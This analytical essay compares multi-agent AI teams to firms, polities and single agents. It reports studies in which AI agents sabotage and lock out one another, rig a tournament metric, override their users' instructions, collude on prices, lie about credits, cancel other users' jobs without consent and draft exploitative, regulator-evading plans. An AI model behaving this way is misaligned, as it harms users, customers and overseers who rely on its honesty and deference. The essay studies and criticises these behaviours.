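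Lean also avoids two weaknesses of using agents as reviewers. It isn't a language model, so it doesn't share the agents' blind spots, and it checks the proof files directly instead of relying on the agents' reports. If a helper falsely reports that a proof is finished, the file will fail Lean's check. If every part and every link between the parts passes, the whole proof is correct.

Duplication also does less harm. When two agents prove the same lemma, the team wastes some tokens but can use either proof, whereas it would have to reconcile two versions of the same code.

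The same automatic checks also help models learn mathematics. According to TechSpot, developers increasingly train models on tasks with a clear pass or fail, such as proofs and programs. The models are therefore likely to be unusually good at the work that is easiest to share among agents. Ethical questions and creative writing can't be checked in this way.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If someone accidentally wrote a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only n = 4, the agents could validly prove only a case that mathematicians settled centuries ago. An agent could also assume the result it was supposed to prove by adding it as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anthropic's first proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib.

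That comparison was possible because Mathlib already contained the theorem's statement. New results often have no trusted formal statement to compare against. Of OpenAI's 372 results in October, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the results a few days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

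## Is the hierarchy a workforce?

Many AI teams look like small companies. Cursor's planners set the work, its workers did it and its reviewers checked it. Anthropic's larger Fermat team had one lead and 999 helpers. In both cases, people chose the goal and the workers received it as assignments from above, as the workforce model predicts.

A manager can also change how an agent behaves. Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop, which did badly financially. The company then gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, with a tool for setting objectives. According to The Decoder, direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the overall results were mixed. Cash may not be the only cause, because Anthropic had also given Claudius other new tools, such as payment links that let it collect money before ordering goods. But a human shopkeeper might also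 have become less generous under a new boss.

### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone gives orders if prices can coordinate an economy without anyone in charge. Prices can do this because workers tend to move to wherever their labour earns more. Yet a workman who moves from one department of a company to another goes "because he is ordered to do so".

Coase answered that markets cost something to use. A buyer has to find out the going price and negotiate a contract for each transaction. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to obey the employer within limits in return for a wage. The employer can decide the details later, which is useful when it doesn't yet know what it will need.

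As a firm grows, its managers have more to direct and make worse use of people and materials. Some inputs also get more expensive, for example because capable people would rather run a small business than one department of a large one. Coase argued that a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

An orchestrator also gives orders, assigning Vienna to a subagent without asking for bids. But Coase's workman could sell his labour elsewhere, so his employer needed his agreement. A subagent has no wage, career or outside offer, and nothing to negotiate. The harness, rather than a contract, sets each agent's limits through the tools it provides.

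Some subagents are closer to contractors than to employees. Coase relied on a legal test, under which an employer may tell an employee how to do the work, while a contractor only has to deliver the agreed result. In Anthropic's 2025 Research system, the orchestrator couldn't redirect a subagent once it had started, so the brief had to cover everything in advance. For Coase, one of the main reasons to employ somebody was to avoid having to spell everything out beforehand. A teammate in Claude Code is more like an employee, because the lead agent can send it messages partway through the job.

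Coase's limits on the size of firms apply only partly. An orchestrator with too many reports to read can make worse decisions, as an overstretched manager does. But if there is spare hardware, the thousandth copy costs no more to run than the first, and copies don't leave to start their own businesses.

Firms also depend on talking taking much less time than working. An hour's meeting is worthwhile if it saves a team a month of misdirected effort. For agents, as Anthropic observes, passing on context takes about as many tokens as acting on it. If a subagent must read 50,000 tokens of background before doing 50,000 tokens of work, the briefing doubles the total. Giving the job to an agent that already knows the background may take fewer tokens. An operator can also fork an agent with useful context, or end one that is no longer needed, so operators have less reason than firms to spend years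 developing specialists.

### Delegates who know more than their boss

The principal–agent problem combines conflicting interests with hidden information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. The chance of a find worth $2,000 is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he slacks. Otherwise the find is worth $500.

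In the example, the miner has no reason to work hard on a fixed wage, and the expected find is worth $1,000. A $100 bonus for a large find is just enough to make hard work worthwhile. Hard work raises the expected find to $1,500, and the owner keeps about $1,433 after the expected cost of the bonus.

Economists call the miner's case moral hazard, because the owner can't observe his actions. They call it adverse selection when a delegate or seller hides information before the deal, as a dealer does when he knows a used car is faulty. Firms respond with bonuses, inspections and careful hiring.

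Rauba and colleagues argue that teams of AI agents have the same problem. They are right about the information. A subagent's context contains material the orchestrator never sees, and the orchestrator usually can't see the reasoning behind the subagent's report either.

Their evidence about conflicting interests is weaker. They cite simulated tests in which models misbehaved when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with their instructions. Those tests set a model against the people in charge of it, so they don't show that a subagent would work against an orchestrator running on the same weights. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although that could change once agents serve different principals.

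Slacking in particular may not carry over from human workers to subagents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk. A bonus wouldn't motivate a subagent that can't spend it and will stop existing when the task ends. The nearest equivalent to a bonus is reinforcement learning, but that changes the model's weights before the subagent exists.

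Training rewards can also go wrong in much the same way as bonuses. Hadfield and Koh compare them to incomplete contracts because a developer, like an employer, can't specify everything it wants. An agent may therefore learn to pursue something slightly different from what its developer intended. In human firms, informal agreements cover many of the gaps in contracts, because colleagues share norms and want to stay on good terms. A subagent that ends when it submits its report has no such relationship to protect, and has to fill gaps in its brief with assumptions it learned in training.

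The 2026 paper *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* notes that a delegate with exactly the same incentives as its principal can still do something the principal doesn't want, because the two have different information. The Lisbon subagent that left street cleaning out of its report had nothing to gain from the omission. Paying it more wouldn't have helped, but a clearer brief might have. For teams of copies, the theory's advice on monitoring and reporting is therefore more useful than its advice on pay.

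### A firm made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel gives the boldest account of what copying AIs could do for a company. He is writing about future AIs that can do almost anything a person can, and he gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

Patel begins by arguing that Google can't hire a million engineers as good as its best, but a company with one AI engineer of that standard could copy it, along with its judgement and tacit knowledge. It could also copy whole teams that had already worked well together.

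Patel expects copying to change management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on filtered reports and 30,000 middle managers. Patel imagines replacing those managers with copies of an "AI Sundar" that review every code change and answer every customer according to a single vision. He writes that there is "no principal-agent problem" inside such a firm. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything its copies saw, perhaps by absorbing their knowledge into its weights.

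Following Coase, Patel infers that firms would grow much larger because coordinating them would cost so much less. But he doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the economy, since even a very clever planner needs profits and losses to learn when it is wrong. He also expects a worse principal–agent problem between the company and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing compared with the AIs running it.

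Patel is right that copying removes much of the trouble of hiring. Anthropic could start 999 helpers without interviewing anyone. But today's subagents can't merge what they learn the way he imagines. They send back short reports, and their weights stay the same while they work. If a copy of the boss runs the Lisbon office, it will soon know things about Lisbon that the boss doesn't. Even if identical values removed every conflict of interest, the boss would still have to rely on the copy's reports.

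A firm of copies also gives up an advantage that human firms have. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, describe a simple economy in which every firm needs both coding and writing, and its weaker skill holds it back. They calculate a firm's competence as the harmonic mean of its average scores for the two skills:

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 for both skills, so its competence is 5. A thousand copies of an agent that scores 3 for both still have a competence of 3. A company could mix different models, or train specialised copies as Patel suggests, but it would have to create the variety that human firms get by hiring different people.

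Imas and colleagues treat coordination as a separate ability. In their example, a firm's coordination score, c, measures how well its members build on one another's work. Output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

With a score of 0.75, roughly that of the coders and writers, the best firm size is 6 workers. It rises to about 17 at 0.9 and to 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so better coders would make each firm more productive but wouldn't make larger firms worthwhile. Patel's picture in effect assumes that AI copies will score above 1.

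The scores are invented, and Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc. They see good reasons why copies might pass the threshold, because copies share weights and can exchange entire files and contexts. But they also report that current agents coordinate poorly. When developers train agents to work together, the agents readily settle into working independently instead of dividing the job. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and gave most of the credit to single agents' ability to work on a problem for a long time.

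### A chief executive in name

Anthropic's game-building experiment tested whether some features of a company would help a group of agents. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours on a browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried a baseline version, one with a chief executive, and one with prescribed teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing.

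These instructions made little difference. Every version produced bad games, with baffling interfaces, steep learning curves and a pace that didn't suit human players. The choice of model had a much clearer effect on how the agents worked together.

| Model | Did the group merge its proposed changes? | Did agents work on the same files? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Few | Yes, but their changes often conflicted |
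| Opus 4.6 | Few | Yes, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 | Most | Hardly at all |
| Mythos Preview | Most | Hardly at all |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Yes, to a relatively high degree |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, or about 11 and 12 per agent. Both often abandoned conflicting proposals, and the share of changes they merged fell steeply as their groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, shared files and still merged most of its work.

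The chief executive in this experiment got its authority from a sentence in the other agents' instructions, whereas a human chief executive can hire people, dismiss them and set their pay. Seymour Cash at least had a tool for setting objectives, and Cursor built its agents' roles into the harness. Job titles may have made little difference for a similar reason. Telling a copy that it is in charge of artistic direction doesn't improve its taste, and Anthropic found that all the models had poor taste in games.

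The experiment doesn't show that hierarchy never matters. In Kim and colleagues' tests, an orchestrator helped greatly with financial analysis but hurt performance on Minecraft puzzles. And Anthropic's agents did so badly that a modest benefit from a chief executive would have been hard to see in the finished games.

### More effective but less ethical

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found a failure that would be familiar in a human company. They gave a single agent and a team running on the same model 12 tasks in which the most profitable or popular solution conflicted with ethical behaviour.

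Ten of the tasks were consultancy jobs, each modelled on a US federal agency's action against a company or individual. The team's managers, specialists and interns sent one another emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them before writing anything.

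In the two software tasks, a project manager divided the work among coders, who approved one another's code. One task was to recommend news articles that would get the most views, using a collection in which false stories tended to attract more readers. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

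In one of the consultancy jobs, a bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans. Its most profitable customers included poor households that kept extending their loans and paying late fees. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and suggested financial education and fairer products instead. A team running on the same model proposed finding customers in postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000 and steering them into refinancing every 18 months. It also recommended keeping documents to defend the plan against regulators. In their summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

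The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The newer Opus 4.5 almost closed the ethics gap between single agents and teams in consultancy and sepsis treatment. In the news task, both became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap stayed as wide. The gap was large with Claude Sonnet 4 but didn't appear consistently with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send their emails or format them correctly.

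The consultancy scores came from an AI grader using ethical criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Because refusals received full marks for ethics, single agents could have scored higher simply by refusing more often. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap for Opus 4.1 fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on a seven-point scale, so most of it remained.

The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the teams' proposals 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The AI grader gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. Both differences are large, but the grader's was twice the size of the human raters', at 1.74 standard deviations compared with 0.87.

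Changing how the agents were organised made little difference here too. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups and other arrangements. The gap depended much more on the model and on whether any agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that dividing the work had narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those doing web searches or financial projections kept to their own tasks. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then left them off later ones. Others added a warning to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it. In one run of the news task, a coder wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had already written a more balanced version, but approved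 the harmful one without comment.

Shen and colleagues compare this with diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to do less because they assume someone else will act. The comparison fits the reviewers best. A coder may look less closely at code that someone else will check, while the reviewer assumes that the coder has already thought about the consequences.

Diffusion of responsibility is a less convincing explanation for the agents that searched the web. They may have stayed silent because they didn't know what the rest of the plan involved, and so didn't know there was a problem. One way to test this would be to show every agent the whole proposal. If the specialists then objected, missing information was probably the cause of their silence. If they still left the decision to others, diffusion of responsibility would be a better explanation.

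If the subagents lack information, a company that divides a sensitive job could help by telling each one what the finished work is for. If they know about the problem but leave it to others, the company would need to give one agent both the duty to object and the power to stop the work. In the tests, adding a review did not close the gap by itself.

### How well the workforce model does

The workforce model fits how these teams get their goals, because people set the overall goal in all of them, even when agents chose how to divide the work. The consultancy teams arguably followed the client's wishes too closely, at the expense of the standards their developer had tried to teach them.

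The test of whether members' aims can diverge gives no clear result. Some of the consultancy agents objected while others carried on, but they had different roles and had seen different information, so the split isn't enough to show that their aims differed.

Unlike a worker, who lasts beyond a single task, a typical subagent ends when it has reported, although some agents stay on for further assignments. Cursor's Field Guide preserves some of what agents learn, but any later copy can read it, so the experience belongs to the organisation rather than to a particular worker.

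The agents also tend to make the same mistakes. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Hadfield and Koh warn that when many firms use copies of one agent, their mistakes may not cancel out. A second copy can still catch mistakes, especially if it sees different material, but it is a weaker check than a colleague with different training.

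The typical failures only partly match those of a human workforce. Vague briefs, duplicated work and ignored objections are all common in human firms, but there is little sign so far of agents serving their own ends. The agents that cut objectors out of their emails had no job or promotion at stake.

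## Is it a polity?

Suppose Lisbon, Vienna, Seoul and Toronto each send an agent to agree on one public ranking of their rubbish charges. Lisbon's charge includes street cleaning, so its agent wants to leave that part out. Vienna's covers only collection, so its agent would rather compare the full bills, which make Vienna look cheap. Even if every agent knew what each bill covers, they would still disagree, because they work for different cities. None of them can give the others orders, so they need to decide in a way that all four will accept.

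This group is starting to look like a polity. Its members have differing aims and have to make at least some of their own rules. A polity also needs some continuity, because members have little reason to rely on a promise if whoever made it won't be around next week to keep it.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar conditions for a society of AI agents. It must have many members that interact over a long time under common rules, and each member must have its own objective and make its own decisions. The objectives needn't differ in content. Traders who all want profit qualify, because each will pursue its own profit at the others' expense, but a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together don't, because their only objective is the joint one.

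Lee and colleagues allow a platform to impose the rules, so a society in their sense needn't govern itself. Self-government depends on who makes the rules for making rules. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) takes this idea from Buchanan and Tullock, who in 1962 distinguished choosing rules from making choices within them. The four cities might never agree on a ranking, but they could agree to let a majority decide such questions if none knew how often it would be in the majority.

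### Disputes under one principal

Agents that work for one principal have much less to settle. Cursor's planners kept undoing each other's changes, but they were all rebuilding the same database, and a shared design document could end the dispute. Some of the consultancy agents that Shen and colleagues studied objected on ethical grounds, but the whole team served one client. If two of the official's subagents disagree about what counts as a household, the official can settle it with one sentence, whereas no single person can do that for four cities that want different things.

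Such teams mostly lack the other two requirements as well. The harness sets most of the rules, and most subagents end when they report.

### Three copies, three instructions

Copies of one model can still have conflicting aims if they get conflicting instructions. Anthropic started three copies of one model and told each to convert the same Python program into a different language. Each copy had its own virtual machine, the program was on a fourth, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model they tested.

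With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and the sabotage escalated. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one refused to carry on, and some in a truce that every agent accepted. In the remaining runs, the conflict was never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In successful runs, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many then cleaned up the damage, apologised in writing and asked a person to step in.

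The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before the lockout was reversed and the agents made peace. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action more quickly.

Once the Rust agent knows that its neighbour was told to use Go, it has no reason to suspect malice. But only one version can replace the original program, so one of the agents will still fail. The agents have identical weights, but their aims, which came entirely from their instructions, really do conflict.

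It is a polity only in a weak sense, though. If three customers had each ordered a different roof for the same house, their builders would call the customers rather than draw up rules for governing themselves. Asking a person to decide was probably the best thing the agents did, but they were appealing to someone above them, which is closer to how a workforce handles a dispute.

### The losers who gave way

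In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter themselves by proposing and running a tournament to see which language performed best. In the case Anthropic describes, Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the program and their users' instructions.

Compared with sabotage, this was good government, because the agents agreed on a test, took part in it and accepted the result without anyone forcing them. People who expect agents with different owners to share systems should want them to be able to do this.

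But the contest was less neutral than it looked. Buchanan and Tullock expected agreement on rules when people are unsure how the rules will affect them, and the Rust agent knew fairly well how they would affect it. It reasoned that its proposal was "self-serving but genuinely principled", and looked for measures that would seem fair to the others but probably favour Rust. One note included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

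The losing agents also conceded a decision that belonged to their users. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement but needs the client's consent to accept it. The user who asked for TypeScript might have chosen it because their colleagues know the language, and a performance test doesn't measure that. When the TypeScript agent conceded, it decided for its user that performance mattered more.

So the agents were right to stop fighting, but it wasn't their place to abandon the instructions. They could have run the same tournament, sent the results to the people concerned as advice, and left the program alone until they heard back. Anthropic makes the wider point that the independence that makes agents useful also makes them harder to oversee and correct. Its count of truces doesn't distinguish truces that left the decision to a person from those in which the agents made it.

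### Sellers that agreed on prices

Rules that agents make for themselves can also hurt everyone else. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a pricing game in which each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, called Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller. If the goods cost 10 and a rival charges 15, a seller can take the whole market by charging 14.99. The rival then has a reason to charge even less, and the price falls towards 10.

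When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct channels, and the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public listings board. The sign of collusion to look for is a price that stays well above cost. Equal prices alone wouldn't prove it, since fierce competitors with the same costs also end up charging the same.

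The price floors are a clear case of members making a rule with nobody above them, but the customers who would have to pay had no say. The matching prices also fit the single-agent model, since copies that reason alike may arrive at the same price without persuading one another. Reasoning alike doesn't guarantee cooperation, since Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Lee and colleagues cite another market experiment in which curbing collusion required strict enforcement by an institution.

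### One agent each, or one for everybody?

Most people's agents will meet over more ordinary matters, such as a restaurant booking. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested four settings in which several users wanted something from the same limited supply. They compared one coordinator serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another. Each request would have been easy for the models on its own.

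The table gives results for three of the settings. For research jobs and software repairs, the score is the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. At the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good.

| What the users shared | Model | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget of tokens for research jobs | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
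| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for adding software repairs before a release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked restaurants and trips together, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

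Conflicting interests explain only part of this. In one of the research scenarios, the users' jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million, so somebody's work had to wait. But in larger teams, most agents never argued about whose work that should be. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. It had often ordered before the message arrived.

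Other agents were too ready to act. In the research setting, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models or on Qwen stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high total score can hide that some users had their work cancelled by another user's agent.

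Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an extra agent with no user of its own. In the research setting, the leader helped teams of every size, even when it could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams with a leader and four or eight users did better than the coordinator. In the release queue, a team with a leader and a known order of priority reached 97%, but Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader.

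For group orders, a leader made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 teams without changes, 45.5% honoured the request, compared with 47.4% when only a leader could place the order. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1%. At the clinic, stricter instructions alone raised Opus 5 teams to 95.3%, above the coordinator's result. The researchers told agents to book urgent patients that day instead of offering alternatives, to act on what other callers told them, and to book before ending the call.

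A leader therefore seems to help when nobody is responsible for ranking competing claims, but not when agents act before reading their messages. The group score also somewhat favours the coordinator, because a user whose job the coordinator drops for the common good might prefer their own agent. Rival companies may also be unwilling to trust one coordinator with all their requests. Paliskara and colleagues warn that real-world shared workspaces may have no leader.

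### Laws that agents wrote

Some researchers have let agents choose binding rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told models to maximise their own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets nothing, so each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

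The researchers added different institutions and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four games.

| Institution | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the history of a partner's past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own history | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
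| A mediator that plays for whoever delegates to it | 70% |
| A binding contract | 80% |

The agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. If a contract makes a lone defector give its partner 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 point and the partner with 2, so each player scores more by cooperating, whatever the other does. The agents could rely on this because the experimenters' software enforced the transfer, so they made rules without having to enforce them.

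Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents pass laws for a shared fishery by majority vote. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round for up to 12 rounds. When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of groups with laws lasted without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

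In the harshest version, the lake could sustain a catch of only 28 units, enough for four agents. Law-making barely helped, raising the share of groups that survived without starvation from zero to 2.5%. The agents often proposed expelling a member but voted it down when they could see who would be expelled. In a test with one such law, approval was 8% when the ballot named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would come later.

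The agents voted partly out of self-interest. Agents running on one Qwen model supported their own expulsion bills 85% of the time when the bill removed someone else, and 3% of the time when it removed them. Agents with the same weights can thus act on different interests when their fates differ. But this self-interest depended heavily on the prompt. Changing a single sentence in it moved the rate at which agents approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91%.

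The company Emergence AI gave its agents more time to develop a political life. In Akkil, Kokku and colleagues' *Emergence World* (2026), ten agents with lasting memories lived together in each simulated town for up to 15 days. Each town had a constitution the agents could amend, and proposals needed 70% approval.

In the town that ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and nobody committed theft, assault or arson. They added 32 articles to their constitution, and 98% of their 332 votes on 58 proposals were in favour. In a town with models from four companies, three of the ten agents survived, and approval was near 55%, the level below which Akkil and colleagues describe voting as gridlocked. These figures come from one representative run of each town and from cheaper models, so they are weak evidence about any particular model. They do suggest that copies may agree so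 readily that a legislature is of little use to them.

The Claude agents voted almost unanimously, but they were less united than their votes suggested. The researchers verified 18 cases in which an agent asked others for credits by claiming to have none when it still had some.

### No reputation to lose

Human institutions help people deal with cheats. Anthropic points out that AI agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", and nobody they work with will remember how they behaved. Hadfield and Koh trace part of the problem to identity. Courts and credit agencies need to know who they are dealing with, and in 2025 AI agents had no equivalent registration system. One possible remedy is to let an agent sue and be sued in its own name, as a corporation can.

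Copying makes even this harder. According to *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a service contract assumes that one lasting provider has the skill, the duty to do the work, the liability and the right to payment. Designers can assign these separately when the provider is an AI. One copy might make a promise, another do the work, and a company collect the money. If the work is bad, it isn't obvious whose reputation should suffer.

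*Tempting the Agent* (2026) raises the danger that an agent might also abandon a bad reputation and start again under another name. Suppose a good name earns a seller $100 a month more than a new one would, and the seller has a chance to steal $500. If a new name takes a year to earn the same trust, stealing costs the seller $1,200 in lost income and isn't worth it. If it takes three months, stealing costs only $300, which is less than the seller gains.

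Fixed identities alone wouldn't be enough. The agents in *CoopEval* couldn't shed their records, yet reputation was the least effective institution. A good record is worth having only if others reward it, and these agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

There have been attempts to fill the gap. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post from a social network for AI agents that offers a payment system with neutral arbitrators, for cases where one agent pays another and gets nothing in return. In another post, an agent declares itself king and tells the others to kneel. It is hard to know how seriously to take either post. Lee and colleagues point out that public posts on Moltbook, a network of this kind, don't show how far human users were directing the agents.

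### Did the researchers create the conflict?

A sceptic could reply that researchers staged all the fighting. Anthropic wrote three incompatible instructions, gave the agents enough control to lock each other out and let them run. A company could prevent that particular conflict by checking its instructions for contradictions first. The experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts happen, and the case of the starving fishermen is even less like anything agents do at work.

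But Anthropic based the migration experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Giving the agents their aims through instructions isn't artificial either, since working agents get theirs the same way. *Worse Together* is harder to dismiss, because its users made ordinary requests and the teams still did badly. Its settings have real counterparts, including software release queues and a food-delivery cart that several people's agents can add to.

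Agents have also organised themselves outside experiments on cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 separately run OpenAI agents found a shared space, formed teams and developed norms for working together, with occasional conflicts. Most of the agents had much the same goal, so the case is better evidence that agents will organise without an assigned leader than that their goals will conflict.

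### The polity model and the five tests

The polity model fits best when agents have divergent aims. Three copies of one AI model worked towards incompatible results, and in the runs that ended in a truce they understood this. The polity model also predicts many of the failures: open conflict, one agent shutting out the rest, and teams that stall because the agents can't decide whose claim comes first.

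The comparison to a polity fits less well when it comes to where goals come from. The agents sometimes bargained over rules, but mostly on behalf of users who had set their aims. That makes them more like delegates than citizens, and when they compromise, they may be giving up their users' aims rather than their own.

Few of the agents lasted long enough to have a shared history. Emergence World's agents kept their memories for up to 15 days, but a truce between three coding agents doesn't bind new copies that get the same instructions the next day. The agents' errors weren't independent either. Members of a real polity would probably differ in how much they suspected a stranger, whereas Anthropic's copies all assumed that the others meant harm.

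Whether a group of agents has any politics seems to depend more on how many principals it serves than on how many agents it has. Anthropic's 1,000 agents were all trying to prove the same theorem, whereas just three agents, each with a different set of instructions, came into conflict.

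## Is it a single agent?

To say that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, as a single mathematician might, is to make three claims about the copies of Claude that did the work: that they share weights, that they share a goal, and that together they act as one agent.

Sharing weights, sharing a goal and being a single agent are different things. Two people who ask the same chatbot for a recipe and for tax advice are using the same weights for unrelated goals. The three copies that fought over a program, and sometimes called a truce, had the same weights but incompatible goals. In Cursor's database team, the Opus 4.8 planners and Composer 2.5 workers had different weights but the same goal. Many teams mix models like this to save money. Four neighbours pushing a car out of the snow also share a goal but are still four people, so a shared goal isn't enough to make a group one agent.

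### A subagent as a tool call

One argument for the single-agent view starts with an agent that works alone. Suppose it researches Lisbon's rubbish charges, writes a half-page summary, clears the tariff tables out of its context and moves on to Vienna. Nobody would say that a second agent had taken over. If the harness instead runs the Lisbon research in a separate context, at the same time as the Vienna research, the same model reads the same pages and writes much the same summary, and the orchestrator ends up with about the same text in its context. On this view, a subagent is a tool for reading more than one context can hold, and the team is one agent that does some of its thinking in separate contexts.

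This would explain why the agents Anthropic tested worked better as one another's tools than as long-lived peers, since a peer with its own continuing job isn't an extension of another agent's context.

The argument has gaps, though. An agent can also call a weather service without the service becoming part of the agent. The lone researcher has the official's whole conversation in its context while it writes the Lisbon summary, whereas the subagent has only a brief. A fork comes closer to being the same agent because it starts with a copy of the conversation. The argument also doesn't cover flat teams, which have no central context for the other agents to extend.

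### Copies that have no reason to bargain

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that a company could grow far larger if all its workers were AGIs that shared the chief executive's aims. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Dai observed that the cost of coordinating people grows faster than the number of people, so at some size a company stops gaining from growth. Much of that cost exists because people want different things, and a company of AGIs with the same aims would avoid nearly all of it. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. Patel's firm of copies is based on much the same idea.

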